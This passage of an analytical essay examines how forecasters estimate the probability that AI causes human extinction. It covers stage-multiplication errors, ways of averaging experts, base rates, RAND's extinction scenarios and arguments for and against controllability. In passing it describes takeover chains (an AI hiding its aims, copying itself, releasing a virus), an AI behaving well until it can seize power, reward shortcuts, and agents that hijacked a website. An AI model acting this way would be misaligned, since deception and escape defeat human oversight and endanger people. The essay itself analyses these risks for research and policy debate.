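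Yudkowsky describes two further errors. The first is listing stages that an event could skip. Arbital's short reference article *Multiple stage fallacy* gives an example from the same forecast. Silver's last stage included a convention fight, which never happened because Trump had already won enough delegates. The second error is avoiding extreme probabilities. If people settle for 60% or 70% at each stage because 90% feels immodest, anyone who wants a low answer can get one by adding stages.

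One famous failure is weak evidence against a method, especially since Yudkowsky chose a case in which the unlikely candidate won. Staged forecasts for candidates who lost as expected get less attention. A commenter on his post quoted a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournament, who recalled that the top forecasters split questions into stages all the time. Yudkowsky also attacked an estimate by the programmer Jeff Kaufman of the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) will work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman agrees that people can misuse the method. Some commenters on Yudkowsky's post could not see the alleged errors in Kaufman's estimate, while another thought Kaufman had probably not adjusted the probabilities of later steps enough for the success of earlier ones.

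Soares makes the same complaint about Carlsmith. If people lean towards 50% whenever they feel unsure, a six-step estimate will drift towards 1 in 64 (1.6%) and a three-step estimate towards 1 in 8 (12.5%). Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspects that it mostly reflects the format. Carlsmith had already tried a three-premise version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

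Soares gets 77% with three premises and 69% with six. He took the drop as a sign of the bias, but it is only 8 percentage points, while he and Carlsmith are 72 points apart. Splitting the argument into more steps may matter more to someone who is less sure of each step. Still, most of their disagreement is about AI, in particular how hard alignment is and whether people would respond sensibly to a warning. Soares points out that the coronavirus pandemic did not lead to a ban on risky virus research. Carlsmith finds that example fairly compelling, but thinks a rogue AI that killed 50 million people would lead to an extreme backlash.

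Soares also shows that the same method can produce a high estimate of catastrophe when applied to survival. Suppose survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). The chance of survival is then only 22.5%. Carlsmith replies that survival doesn't require all three, since people might manage with less time or solve an easy problem without much competence. He is right, and Yudkowsky warned about this mistake of treating optional steps as required. But the example is still a good reason to estimate both catastrophe and survival, because a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 22.5% chance of survival can't both be right.

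Carlsmith's more general answer is that some claims need many things to be true. One example he gives is that on New Year's Day lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Nobody would call it a fallacy to multiply those probabilities. An AI catastrophe of the kind he describes requires at least that someone builds the AI, that alignment isn't trivially easy, and that people fail to deal with the problem.

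### Does a good story push it up?

People can also err in the opposite direction, because a detailed story can seem more probable than a vague one, although every added detail is one more thing that has to be true. This is the *conjunction fallacy*, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous in the early 1980s. They described Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had been concerned about discrimination as a student. Most people judged it more likely that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

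Experts make the same mistake. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. The second group's estimates were higher, because the invasion gave a reason for the break.

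Many accounts of AI catastrophe describe a chain of events, such as an AI hiding its aims, copying itself to other computers, earning money, hiring people to do laboratory work and then releasing a virus. Each event explains the next, so the whole story may seem more plausible than the bare claim that AI will kill everyone, although it cannot be more probable. Carlsmith defends his method with a related point, that compressing an argument into very few premises can hide how many assumptions it depends on.

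People give higher answers when asked directly than when they multiply steps, as we would expect if both errors are common. Kokotajlo's estimates for the steps multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. In a 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk, the average answers to the steps multiplied to 18.7%, while the average direct answer was 23.2%. Carlsmith reports a proportionally larger gap in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, where superforecasters' median answers to his six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their overall median was 1%.

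The gap doesn't show which answer is wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the product is too low, and a defender of splitting would say that the direct answer is too high. Part of the superforecasters' gap may also be arithmetic, because multiplying the median answers for each step can give a different result from taking the median of each person's product, even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose three people consider two steps and answer 90% and 30%, 30% and 90%, and 30% and 30%. The median for each step is 30%, and those medians multiply to 9%. But the three people's own products are 27%, 27% and 9%, so their median is 27%.

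### How to correct both errors

One way to avoid too low an answer when multiplying steps is to imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. Before giving a probability for premise 5, for example, a forecaster would picture a world in which AI has done a trillion dollars of damage and previous warnings didn't prevent it. In that world, alignment is probably hard or governments are slow, and either would make the next failure more likely.

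If a single unknown affects several steps, it is better to make it a separate step. A forecaster could estimate the risk once assuming alignment is hard and once assuming it is easy, then weight the two results by how likely each assumption is. This method gave the correct answer of 27% in the election example. Carlsmith told Soares that a good breakdown should bring out such common causes.

Multiplying conditional probabilities is sound and, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, does not require the steps to be independent. But the result is only the probability of disaster along the listed path. The total must also include disasters that happen in other ways, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human control with no sudden catastrophe. Carlsmith would add one or two percentage points for power-seeking AI that doesn't fit his premises, since someone might, for example,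 build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Soares thinks the allowance should be larger.

*disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* warns that a long list of ways for something to happen can make it look almost inevitable, which is the reverse of the error Yudkowsky complained about. Six independent routes to disaster with a 10% chance each give a 47% chance of at least one. But if all six depend on the same failure of alignment, and that failure has a 10% chance, the total cannot exceed 10%. The remedy is again to use conditional probabilities, by asking how likely the second route is if the first has not led to disaster.

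To avoid being swayed by a vivid story, a forecaster can estimate the probability of the general claim before hearing the details, then check that no detailed version gets a higher one. It also helps to estimate the probability directly and compare it with the result of multiplying the probabilities of each step. If the two disagree, the forecaster should look for a step that seems too low or a route that is missing, and revise whichever number is hard to defend. These checks don't cover the chance that the whole model is wrong, which needs a separate allowance.

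### How to average people who disagree

Careful forecasters will still disagree, and the method of combining their estimates can matter as much as the estimates. Suppose one person puts the risk at 0.4% and another at 40%. The mean is about 20%. A common alternative is the *geometric mean of odds*. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 40% gives odds of 0.4/0.6, or about 0.667, and 0.4% gives odds of about 0.004. Multiplying the two odds and taking the square root gives 0.052, or a probability of about 5%.

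Whether the plain mean or the geometric mean is right depends on why the two people disagree. Suppose they hold incompatible theories, and a listener thinks each theory equally likely to be correct. In 1,000 situations like this, 500 would have a 40% risk and produce 200 disasters, and the other 500 would have a 0.4% risk and produce two. The overall risk is therefore about 20%, which is the plain mean. The geometric mean makes more sense if both people are looking at the same evidence and one tends to overestimate the risk by about the same factor as the other underestimates it. The researcher Jaime Sevilla recommends the geometric mean as the default for combining forecasts, partly because it did better than the plain mean and the median in two large comparisons, but makes an exception for models whose assumptions exclude one another.

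The estimates from Carlsmith's twelve reviewers show how much the choice can matter. The figures below use 77% for "over 77%" and 0.001% for one reviewer's "under 0.001%".

| | All twelve reviewers | Without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 17% | 18% |
| Median | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% | 3.4% |

These reviewers' average estimate of the risk is 17% using the plain mean and 1.3% using the geometric mean. The plain mean depends mostly on the few highest estimates and barely changes whether a low one is 1% or one in a million. The geometric mean is very sensitive to estimates near zero, so Thorstad's alone cuts it by more than half. That is a lot of influence for one answer, especially as few people can tell a probability of one in a thousand from one in a hundred thousand by introspection.

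### The attempt to "dissolve" AI risk

Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, argued in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022) that ignoring uncertainty about the individual steps makes the risk look too high. Bates ran the 2022 survey mentioned above, in which 42 readers of three online forums gave probabilities for a version of Carlsmith's steps, assuming that someone builds human-level AI. A computer then picked one answer to each step at random, multiplied them, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or more. Bates's best estimate, the geometric mean of the odds, was 1.6%.

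So many results are low because one low probability makes the whole product low, and no later step can raise it. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, even if the sixth step is certain. Bates borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humans have seen no aliens. They argued that even if the expected number of civilisations is high, there can still be a good chance that none are nearby.

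Readers of the essay raised two main objections. The first is that the simulation mixes answers from different people as though they were unrelated. If a pessimist gives 90% for all six steps and an optimist gives 10%, their overall estimates are 53% and 0.0001%, with a plain mean of 27%. But if a computer picks at random between their answers at each step, the mean of the results is only 1.6% (the match with Bates's headline figure is a coincidence). This is the same error as in the election example, and the one Yudkowsky described. Someone who is wrong about one step is more likely to be wrong about the others. Bates acknowledged that correlated steps are a serious weakness of the method, but found only modest correlations between the respondents' answers.

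The second objection is about the averaging. If half of all possible worlds have a 1% risk and the other half have a 40% risk, the chance of disaster is 20.5%, even though half the worlds are fairly safe. A person deciding how much to spend on prevention needs that number, which is the plain mean. Bates replied with figures that show how much each choice matters.

| | Plain mean | Geometric mean of odds |
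|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed between respondents | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Mixing the answers cuts the plain mean nearly in half, and switching to the geometric mean then divides it by six. Most of the reduction therefore comes from a choice of average that has little to do with uncertainty about the steps. Bates said that the preference for the geometric mean was weak and that the main point was the spread of results. That point still holds, because if the risk is either very low or very high, it is worth spending a lot to find out which. Bates suggests starting with whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over. But the simulation doesn't show that the risk is 1.6%, and its inputs are the opinions of 42 forum readers.

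### When more experts make the average worse

Asking more people gives a more reliable average for many questions. But Roger Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, argues that it can make the average less reliable when experts give single best guesses. Cooke examined forecasts from several fields, collected over decades, for which the true values later became known. The errors were *fat-tailed*, meaning that enormous misses were far more common than under a bell curve.

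An average of fat-tailed guesses may never stabilize as more are added. The average height of 1,000 people barely changes when one more person joins them, but their average wealth can double if that person is a billionaire. In an extreme case, the Cauchy distribution, the average of 1,000 draws is as unpredictable as a single draw. Cooke's simulations show that extreme guesses can keep appearing often enough to disrupt the average however many experts take part. With real experts, larger and more diverse panels did worse.

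Cooke's warning applies only partly to p(doom). A probability cannot be above 100%, so the plain mean of enough estimates from the same population will eventually settle. The geometric mean is less protected from extreme estimates, because an estimate can be arbitrarily close to zero. The warning is most relevant to the quantities behind the steps, such as the year in which human-level AI arrives or the cost of the first serious accident, where a single wild guess can distort the average.

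Cooke recommends asking each expert for a range of values with probabilities, and averaging those distributions instead of the best guesses. With this method, larger and more diverse panels became more accurate, and giving more weight to experts who had done well on questions with known answers improved the results further. Forecasters could use this method now for arrival dates and accident costs. It is harder to apply to Carlsmith's fifth premise, because no AI system has ever done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, so nobody has a record of predicting what happens next.

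## The case that extinction is very unlikely

People who put the risk of extinction at about 1% or less argue that humanity has survived every technology so far and that killing everyone would be very hard. They also expect developers to get better at shaping what AI systems do, and societies to react to smaller disasters before one causes extinction. They rarely claim that advanced AI is sure to be safe. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who criticized the counting argument, put the risk at 1% in 2023. Superforecasters as a group also give low figures, and Thorstad's answers to Carlsmith imply a far lower figure.

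An estimate can be low even if none of the figures behind it is extreme. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that anybody builds superintelligent agents this century, 10% that their aims are dangerous and nobody corrects them, 20% that such an AI overcomes human resistance, and 10% that everyone then dies. The product is 0.1%. Yudkowsky's complaint about Silver applies to the last figure, because an AI that has already overcome all resistance could probably do much else. Raising that figure to 50% makes the product 0.5%, which is still low. So the case depends on the reasons for each figure.

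### Starting from the historical record

Forecasters often begin with a *base rate*, meaning how often events of a certain kind have happened, and then adjust for what is special about the case. *Red-teaming existential risk from AI* argues that because humans have never gone extinct, the base rate is zero, and any estimate of the threat from technology should start there.

Taken literally, this means starting from a probability of zero, which can't be right. Evidence multiplies the odds, and zero times anything is zero, so someone who started there would still put the chance of extinction at zero after an AI had killed half of humanity. Laplace's rule gives a more usable starting point. *Homo sapiens* has survived for roughly 3,000 centuries, so the rule puts the chance of extinction in the next century at 1 in 3,002, or about 0.03%. If someone counts technologies instead, and thinks 100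 past ones were important enough to compare with AI, the chance that the next one ends humanity is 1 in 102, or about 1%. With only 20 such technologies, it would be 4.5%.

To raise an estimate of extinction from 0.03% to 10%, a person needs evidence that is more than 300 times as likely if AI is going to kill everyone as if it isn't. Many sceptics think that analogies with evolution and odd behaviour in tests are much weaker than that. It is fair to ask for such strong evidence, but it is more common than it sounds. When a stranger mentions being born on 29 February, most people believe it at once, although the odds against it were 1,460 to 1. A low base rate is therefore not enough to settle the matter, and sceptics also have to show that the arguments about AI are weak.

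It is also unclear which survival record to use. Humanity's long record mostly concerns natural dangers such as supervolcanoes. *Global catastrophic risk*, a reference article from 2021, points out that this record offers no similar assurance about dangers people create, because humanity had then survived only 75 years with nuclear weapons and future technologies have no record at all. If we count the nuclear age as one century survived, Laplace's rule gives a one-in-three chance of extinction in the next, but a single trial is too little evidence to make that figure believable. Earlier technologies also differ from AI agents in an important way, since a steam engine could explode but could not look for a way around its operators.

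*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) instead uses the record of what happened to existing species when a more capable one appeared, including the large animals that died out soon after humans arrived and the island birds that invasive mammals wiped out. The share of species lost ranged from zero to 67%. The weighted average was 6.69% using the arithmetic mean and 0.524% using the geometric mean, so the choice of mean alone changes the starting estimate about thirteenfold. Humans drove many of those species to extinction without meaning to, which fits Yudkowsky and Soares's account of how AI might treat people. But most species survived, and none of the species that died out could understand the threat or organize against it. Some critics think AI has no valid reference class, in which case history can't support either a low or a high estimate.

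### How hard it is to kill everyone

*Extinction of the human species* explains that a catastrophe that causes extinction has to kill virtually everyone, in all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. In 2025, Michael Vermeer and colleagues at the research organization RAND examined whether AI could cause such a catastrophe, not whether it would want to. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They didn't count the collapse of civilization as extinction.

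They judged that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to kill everyone. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads in total, and people are too numerous and too scattered for the warheads to hit them all. Vermeer writes in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that an AI that set off warheads over the places with the most to burn would still produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

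Pathogens worried Vermeer's team more. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To reduce 8 billion people to 4,000, an attacker would have to kill 99.99995% of them. But the team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably kill close to 100% of people, and that AI could help to spread them. The AI would then have to reach isolated groups of survivors, and to keep operating after most of the people who run power stations and data centres had died. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's conclusion that they could neither determine whether this was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

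Deliberate climate change came closest to refuting their hypothesis. Some manufactured gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the Earth uninhabitable. Vermeer and his colleagues called this "a true extinction threat", with or without AI, but found it unclear what AI would contribute. Whoever tried it would have to make the gases on an enormous scale and hide both the work and its effects.

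RAND concluded that in each scenario an AI would need to have extinction as its objective, connect to key physical systems, keep operating without human maintenance, and persuade or deceive people to avoid detection. If ordinary automation goes far enough, it could supply the physical connections and the independence from human maintenance. Yudkowsky and Soares would dispute that the AI needs the objective, because they think people could die as a side effect of the AI's industrial activity. RAND didn't examine that possibility.

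So only one of the three routes to extinction seemed to be ruled out, and the team gave no probability for the other two. They also accepted that a capable adversary might combine methods, so that no single method would have to kill nearly everyone, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. The analysis is good evidence that extinction is difficult to bring about, but weaker evidence that it is unlikely, because that also depends on how capable the attacker is and how long it can keep trying.

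The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that a future AI need not limit itself to these three methods. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) classify ways AI could cause the death of all or almost all humans, which they present as avoidable. A reader of the Observatory's article replied that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and asked for an example of a strategy that would work.

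The Observatory's main objection is that those who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants. An AI that gained control in a similar way could then take any amount of time to kill the remaining people.

This is a good criticism of RAND's arithmetic, which assumes that the attacker has to kill nearly everyone before it has won. But if it is right, extinction depends much more on motive, because an AI that is already in control has less need to kill people for its own safety. The German occupiers of the Netherlands murdered most Dutch Jews but left most of the population alive. Whether an AI would also leave most people alive depends on how much it wanted the resources they live on and whether it cared about them at all.

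Experts also disagree about the physical limits. Vermeer's team thought some people would probably survive even if an AI launched every nuclear weapon. But *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* named two threats with "extinction potential" this century: nuclear war followed by famine, and malicious AI, including its use to create new bioweapons. The commission thought both had a low probability. Still, if experts can't agree on whether nuclear weapons could cause extinction after eighty years of their existence, nobody should be very sure about technologies that a superintelligence might invent.

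### Does training already work well enough?

The RAND analysis assumes an AI that is trying to kill everyone. Belrose and Pope think developers can probably prevent an AI from trying to do so. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), they put the risk of extinction at 1% and call it "a tail risk worth considering". The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who quotes them in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, is much more pessimistic.

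Belrose and Pope point out that most children grow up to be decent people even though their parents can't see or adjust the connections in their brains. AI developers can read and change every number inside a network, and training adjusts them automatically to make the wanted behaviour more likely. Developers can also copy a system, test it in thousands of invented situations and start again if they dislike the result. Belrose and Pope add that human values are easy to learn, so an AI trained on human writing picks up ordinary moral judgements well before it is clever enough to plot against anyone. They don't count jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its restrictions) as evidence that AI is uncontrollable, because a jailbroken AI is doing what its user wants.

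Pope had already argued against a more specific fear, the "sharp left turn", in which an AI suddenly becomes far more capable and its good behaviour fails to keep up. The usual precedent is humans, who went from stone tools to spacecraft in very little evolutionary time. Pope attributes that leap to people learning to pass on what they knew, so that each generation no longer had to start with only what its genes provided. AI training already accumulates knowledge in this way, Pope argues, so it won't produce the same leap. The essay won a $50,000 first prize from Open Philanthropy, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*.

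*Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* accepts the point about jailbreaks but says that people worried about extinction don't base their case on them. It argues that developers can read and change the numbers in a network but that this doesn't let them control what the AI thinks about, because they don't understand how the network works. Tests may also miss the problem, since a sufficiently clever AI would recognize that a chance to take over was simulated. If pleasing people always coincides with a press of the "thumbs-up" button, training can't separate an AI that cares about pleasing people from one that cares about the button, as in the painted barn example. The comparison with children is also less reassuring than it seems, because societies don't rely on upbringing alone but also have police and try not to give anyone unlimited power.

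Three years later, the evidence is mixed. Scribner reports that experts generally agree that today's chatbots aren't plotting to end the world, which fits Belrose and Pope's view. Scribner also reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. That finding is about ability, so it doesn't show how an AI would behave if it could take over. Scribner also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, including OpenAI agents that hijacked a German website.

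Training has changed as well. In 2023 it mostly meant imitating human writing, which Belrose and Pope expected to produce good values. Companies now also train agents by rewarding success on long tasks, which strengthens the incentive to find shortcuts the developers didn't intend. Belrose and Pope's argument is therefore stronger for chatbots than for the agents companies are now building. It would still be strong if each new system were only slightly more capable than the last, because developers could correct faults while they were small. Progress faster than nearly everyone expected doesn't prove that there will be a sudden jump in capability, but it leaves less time between one system and the next.

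### Would institutions adapt in time?

Narayanan and Kapoor reject numerical estimates of extinction, but the account of how technologies spread in their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) supports a low one. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products, and both from the adoption of those products by people and organizations. A breakthrough in methods can come suddenly, but they expect its largest effects on society to take decades.

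Their main precedent for slow adoption is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, its benefits hardly showed in productivity figures, because owners first had to redesign their factories around it. The need for safety slows adoption further. AlphaZero, an AI system that learns games by playing against itself, became better than any human at chess within hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took over two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people.

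Organizations also find faults when they start using a system. A tool for detecting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) seemed accurate in testing, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. Regulators respond to larger failures. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices that automated trading may have contributed to, they introduced new "circuit breakers" that pause trading. If AI gains power only as organizations hand it over, people should have many chances to notice dangerous behaviour while the damage is still limited.

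One objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that AI has advanced much faster than most people predicted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Axios that models are "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities" and developing faster than people can anticipate. But Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds however fast the methods improve, so this doesn't refute it. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* makes a better objection. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but points out that this doesn't make AI a continuation of past technologies.

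Narayanan and Kapoor also say that they describe the median outcome and haven't tried to quantify probabilities. A median outcome without a catastrophe is compatible with either a 1% or a 20% risk of extinction, so even a reader who finds their account convincing can't get a figure of 1% from it.

Slow adoption protects people less when the danger comes from a person or an AI that doesn't wait for institutions to adopt the technology. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this about human attackers in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). Against misuse they rely on *resilience*, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When computer worms began to cause billions of dollars of damage, companies paid people to report flaws, improved their software and distributed fixes faster, and governments didn't restrict access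 to the internet. Tools that find flaws on a scale no human can match have been free for years, and defenders have used them well. An attack with a biological weapon also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can make each of these harder to get.

But they don't think the transition will be smooth by default. They say schools, hospitals and power grids "will be at real risk" and that the US government has done little so far to make society more resilient. Narayanan is more confident in the slides *AI as Normal Technology*, concluding about catastrophic risks that "We have work to do but we're on track." If safety depends on work that governments have barely begun, past adaptation is only moderate evidence that they will finish it in time.

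Learning from smaller disasters also works best when they are accidents. The sepsis tool and the automated trading systems did not conceal their faults. An AI that wanted power would have a reason to behave well until it could take it, since a failed attempt might lead people to shut it down. Early systems may well lack the foresight and self-control to do this, so a revealing failure is still quite likely. But people would then have to act on it, and Soares's example of risky virus research after the coronavirus pandemic suggests that they might not.

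### Do people exaggerate these risks?

Thorstad criticizes the study of existential risk in general. Vanderbilt University's article about his work, *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023), lists estimates it considers "pessimistically high", including a one-in-six risk of existential catastrophe this century and a one-in-two risk that civilization collapses. *Critical Review of The Precipice*, which assesses Toby Ord's estimates, says that exaggeration of risks to humanity is very common and quotes Ord's own advice against it. A history of exaggeration is a good reason to check new estimates carefully and perhaps to lower them somewhat, but it doesn't show by how much.

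Thorstad's own answers to Carlsmith are at the other extreme, multiplying to one in five million. Allowing for even a small chance that his reasoning is mistaken could make that figure hundreds of times higher. Estimates of one in a thousand are much easier to defend than estimates of one in a million.

Thorstad also argues that people exaggerate the *value* of reducing existential risk. In one paper, he argues that pessimism about the risk weakens the case for prevention. Suppose every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity can expect to survive about four more centuries, and at 0.1% about 1,000. In either case, removing all the risk from this century adds the value of one century. Prevention is worth vastly more only if later centuries are much safer than this one.

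Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, lists three more errors. The first is focusing on the cumulative risk over a very long time instead of the risk in each period. Even lowering the chance of extinction over the next 1,000 centuries from near certainty to 99% requires an average risk below 0.5% per century. The other two are ignoring the dangers that would remain after one is removed, and neglecting how populations grow and shrink. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, argues that these corrections weaken the case for preventing extinction less than Thorstad thinks.

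None of the three corrections makes extinction less probable. Someone could accept all three and still think AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone by 2100. They would only conclude that preventing extinction is worth less than some philosophers say.

### A low risk of extinction can hide a high risk of disempowerment

Suppose one person gives AI a 5% chance of permanently taking control from humans, and a 20% chance of killing everyone if it does. Another gives a 50% chance of a takeover, and a 2% chance that it kills everyone. Both put the risk of extinction at 1%, although the second thinks humanity has an even chance of permanently losing control.

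RAND's arithmetic does not help choose between them, because it concerns how hard it is to kill everyone, and the surrender of the Netherlands shows that an attacker can take control with far fewer deaths. The historical record is also less reassuring about takeover than about extinction, because humanity has never died out but societies have often lost control of their future to better-armed ones. Of the four arguments, only those about training and institutions give much reason to expect people to stay in charge.

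The probability of extinction also depends on the deadline. An AI that took control in 2060 might leave people alive for centuries, then kill them to use the land for something else. Someone who expected this could, without contradiction, give a very low probability of extinction by 2100 and a high probability that AI eventually causes it.

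## The case against putting any number on it

The arguments so far all lead to a probability, even if Yudkowsky would rather not state his. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor say governments should ignore such probabilities, including the low ones. They accept that a one-off event can have a probability, and they don't mind academics or companies forecasting extinction. But they think a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept. If someone announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, we would ask for the evidence before acting. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters have no evidence that would justify a particular probability of extinction from AI.

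### Where a number could come from

Most estimates of risk come from past cases. An insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers. Someone has to decide which drivers count as similar, but that choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Political events are harder to classify. Tetlock suggests that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. The fate of other species is surely some evidence about what could follow a loss of control, but too weak to support a figure that a sceptic would have to accept.

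Theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact big enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones. They know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate how often a huge asteroid will hit. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable theory of AI. Some researchers estimate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but even if they are right, we still wouldn't know whether people could control it.

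A reader of the essay pointed out another difference. Scientists can calculate the risk from asteroids if nobody tries to deflect them, and then ask how much a defence would help. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, as part of making a product that works.

Without a theory, even plenty of data would not be enough to estimate the risk. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which deadlier attacks were rarer in a very regular way. Extending the trend to an attack that kills everyone gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction from terrorism in the next 50 years. But titotal advises against taking this figure seriously, because the trend holds for attacks that differ in size by a factor of about 1,000, and the calculation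 extends it by another factor of ten million. If the trend line bent down very slightly, the estimate could be 1,000 times lower.

### Would a good record help?

A forecaster with neither data nor theory can still point to a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at predicting elections carries over to AI, and argue that records can't reveal whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event and report it, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. It would take about a trillion forecasts for their Brier scores to have a 95% chance of showing that this forecaster is worse.

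The trillion figure assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, which gives luck a large effect on the comparison. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out and about 80,000 questions are enough. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, about 800 are enough. A forecaster who kept giving 1% to one-in-a-million events would look suspect even sooner, because if 300 events each really had a 1% chance, there would be only about a 5% chance that none of them happened. Researchers could therefore detect this error by asking about many unlikely events with near deadlines. But they would still have to show that skill on those questions extends to questions about superintelligence, which nobody has done.

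Narayanan and Kapoor also think that numbers mislead the officials who use them. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, which bewildered experts. In such cases an expert expresses a vague fear as a number, and an official takes from it a vague feeling that may be quite different from the expert's. Allowing for model uncertainty doesn't make the number more exact, because no model can calculate the chance that it is itself wrong, so that part of the estimate is always a judgement.

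### Two meanings of probability

In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before they were six. Anyone could repeat his sums or compare them with the next year's deaths. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* (2026) calls this kind of probability objective, because it describes how often something happens, and contrasts it with a credence, which is subjective. Every p(doom) is a credence. The only formal requirement is that a person's credences be consistent with one another, so one person can say 95% and another 50% without either violating it. Many people who hear an expert give a p(doom) on the news probably mistake it for the kind of probability Graunt calculated.

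The problem of finding comparable cases remains even if the number is called a personal belief. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued that anyone who gives a probability to a one-off event first has to decide what kind of event it is. Extinction from AI could be classed as a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a species, or the arrival of a new kind of intelligence. Each description suggests a different figure, and Cosmos Institute sees no principled way to choose among them.

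The essay also uses the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between *risk*, where people can calculate the odds, as in roulette, and *uncertainty*, where they can't. *Dark Speculation* (2025) goes further and claims that with advanced AI, people can't even think of all the relevant events. With a new drug, by contrast, doctors know what liver damage is and only need to find out how likely it is at a given dose. A probability calculation needs a list of distinct outcomes, and nobody can complete that list for AI. But extinction is easy to define even if some of the routes to it are unknown, and a forecaster can set aside a share of the probability for those routes, as Samotsvety did, so an incomplete list makes the estimate less reliable but not meaningless.

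In its essay, Cosmos Institute mainly objects that nothing could prove a p(doom) wrong. One day's weather can't prove a 30% chance of rain wrong either, but we trust that figure because of the forecaster's record. Cosmos Institute accepts this defence for ordinary forecasts, so its objection, like Narayanan and Kapoor's, is that p(doom) has no such record behind it.

The essay goes too far in concluding that a p(doom) contains no information about the world. If an engineer who had just inspected a bridge gave it a 30% chance of collapsing this year, most people would stay off it, even if the engineer had never made a forecast before. A credence is informative when the person who holds it has relevant evidence and has thought about it sensibly. It is fair to ask whether AI researchers have such evidence about extinction, but the definition of probability can't settle that question.

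Cosmos Institute recommends that researchers test narrower claims, such as whether a particular training method makes an AI deceptive. That is good advice, but the institute admits that the results would not by themselves show how much to spend on alignment versus preparing for pandemics.

### Deutsch on knowledge that nobody has yet

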